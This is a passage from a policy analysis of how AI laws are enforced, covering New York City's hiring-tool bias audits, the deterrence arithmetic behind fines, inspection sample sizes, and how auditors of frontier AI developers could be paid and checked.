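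Most current proposals would instead make it easier for people to complain or sue. Hoodline (2026) reported that a bill Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and public outreach. The proposed POWER Act would let individuals and workers sue over unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Neither would help an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her. The POWER Act would also let nonprofits sue, which may matter more, since nonprofits and universities have found more of the audits than the city has. However, the Act may not cover hiring.

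Complaints could work better for frontier models, because an engineer at an AI company can see when the company skips a safety test. The New York Attorney General's office has encouraged AI industry employees to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Whether they do will depend mostly on how well the law protects them.

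### When skipping the audit pays

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer without one pays a fine of $50,000 if the city finds out. An employer that cares only about money will skip the audit unless

chance of detection × $50,000 > $20,000

so the chance has to exceed 40%. The table varies the assumptions.

| Cost of the audit | Expected legal cost of publishing it | Cost if the city finds out | Chance of detection needed |
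|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | None | $50,000 | 40% |
| $20,000 | None | $70,000 (the fine plus a late audit) | 29% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 100% |
| $20,000 | None | $547,500 | 4% |

The largest fine in the table is the theoretical maximum for a year that Wright and colleagues calculate, at $1,500 a day. With a fine that size, the city would need to catch only about one offender in 25. But the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so an employer can't easily predict what it would pay. The chance of detection also seems to have been far below one in 25 for an employer that published nothing.

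The row with legal costs describes a real problem, because an employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence against it. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that in December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if unintended. Courts had already largely accepted such claims. The rule benefits applicants, but it also makes an honest audit riskier to publish. In the example, no amount of inspection makes publishing worthwhile unless the fine goes up.

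Lawmakers can give employers a reason to test for bias without requiring audits. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires only notices, but it allows evidence of anti-bias testing to count when somebody brings a discrimination claim, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Some employers published audits when almost nobody was checking, so money is not the only consideration. Cautious lawyers, reputation and a wish to obey the law also have some influence, but mainly on employers that would behave fairly well anyway.

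In 2025 the department described its approach as "education-first". An employer that expects a warning and time to comply before any fine loses nothing by waiting for the warning. Warnings make sense in a law's first year, when many employers haven't heard of it. After that, the city could reserve them for mistakes in published audits and fine employers that haven't published an audit. It would also have to check that employers fix their breaches, which the Comptroller found the department had not done.

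### How many employers to check

An authority doesn't need to inspect everybody to learn whether breaches are common. Suppose, again for illustration, that it picks employers at random, checks each one thoroughly, and finds no breach. If 5% of all employers were in breach, the chance of 59 clean checks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 clean checks show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of employers are in breach. For any other rate b, the number of checks is

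n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − b)

which gives 29 checks to rule out a rate of 10% and 299 to rule out 1%. If the inspectors do find breaches, they have an estimate. With 12 breaches in 59 checks, the rate would be about 20%, give or take ten percentage points.

At two days each, 59 checks would take one inspector 118 working days, a little over half a working year. An agency with limited resources can manage that, and the city would learn far more from the checks than it did from its review of 32 companies.

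The calculation assumes that the inspector notices every breach in the cases she checks. If she notices only a share s of them, 59 clean checks rule out only breach rates above about 5% ÷ s. The department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, its reviewers were catching about 6% of breaches, and 59 clean checks by them would have ruled out only rates above roughly 84%. The department should train its reviewers before it adds more reviews.

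Because there are only a few frontier developers, an inspector could check every one and sample records within each. She could choose at random 59 of the safety tests a company says it ran and ask for the logs. If all 59 logs exist and match the published results, probably fewer than about 5% of the company's claims are unsupported. The check would not show whether the company ran the right tests.

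### Auditors instead of officials

A legislature that won't pay for inspectors can require companies to hire auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires this of frontier developers, while California's SB 813 would let them choose whether to do so. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that auditors enrol with the state, which would take reports of misconduct.

The federal version is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. A company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking the law, although it would be breaking its promise.

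Auditors can bring skills that a city or state can't hire, and the companies pay the auditors. New York City has tried this, and its experience suggests questions to ask about any such scheme.

New York City's law bars anyone who helped to build or sell a hiring tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the seller, from auditing it. But the employer still pays the auditor and can choose another one the next year. One auditor in the 2025 study gave tools a "pass" even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a client, though clients may not have posted their failures.

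There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment that Wright and colleagues cite, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to randomly selected factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed.

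A fee on large frontier developers, like the one that funds New York's DIGIT, could pay auditors whom the state picks. Choosing them at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of those have already worked with the developers.

**Checking auditors.** Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* notes that the city keeps no list of approved auditors, so it cannot remove a bad auditor from one. The calculation in the deterrence example also applies to auditors. If an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth $20,000, and the state repeats one audit in 20, the penalty for dishonesty must exceed $400,000 to make honesty the more profitable choice. An auditor with 30 such clients would lose $600,000 if the state barred it from the work. Enrolment of the kind that AB 1405 proposed is useful mainly because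 the state can withdraw it from dishonest auditors.

Auditors also need access to models and records. Auditors of hiring tools in New York City often struggled to get the data they wanted from the companies that sell the tools, because the city's law puts its duties on employers rather than on those companies. An AI developer controls its own model and records, so a law can require it to give auditors access to them. The law should specify what auditors can see, because otherwise the developer will decide.

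Local Law 144 does not require any action on a bad audit result, which leaves the matter to the city's Commission on Human Rights. About 61 of the 116 published audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, but no rule requires the commission to read them. A low ratio is not proof of discrimination, especially for a group with few applicants, but these audits would be a reasonable place to start. The department could send them to the commission without any new law.

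The consequences of auditing a frontier developer depend on the standard the auditor applies. If an auditor finds that a large developer in California or New York skipped a test its safety framework promised, the state's Attorney General can take the breach to court. But no current duty in either state clearly gives anyone grounds to act if the auditor finds that the developer kept every promise and that the promises were too weak.
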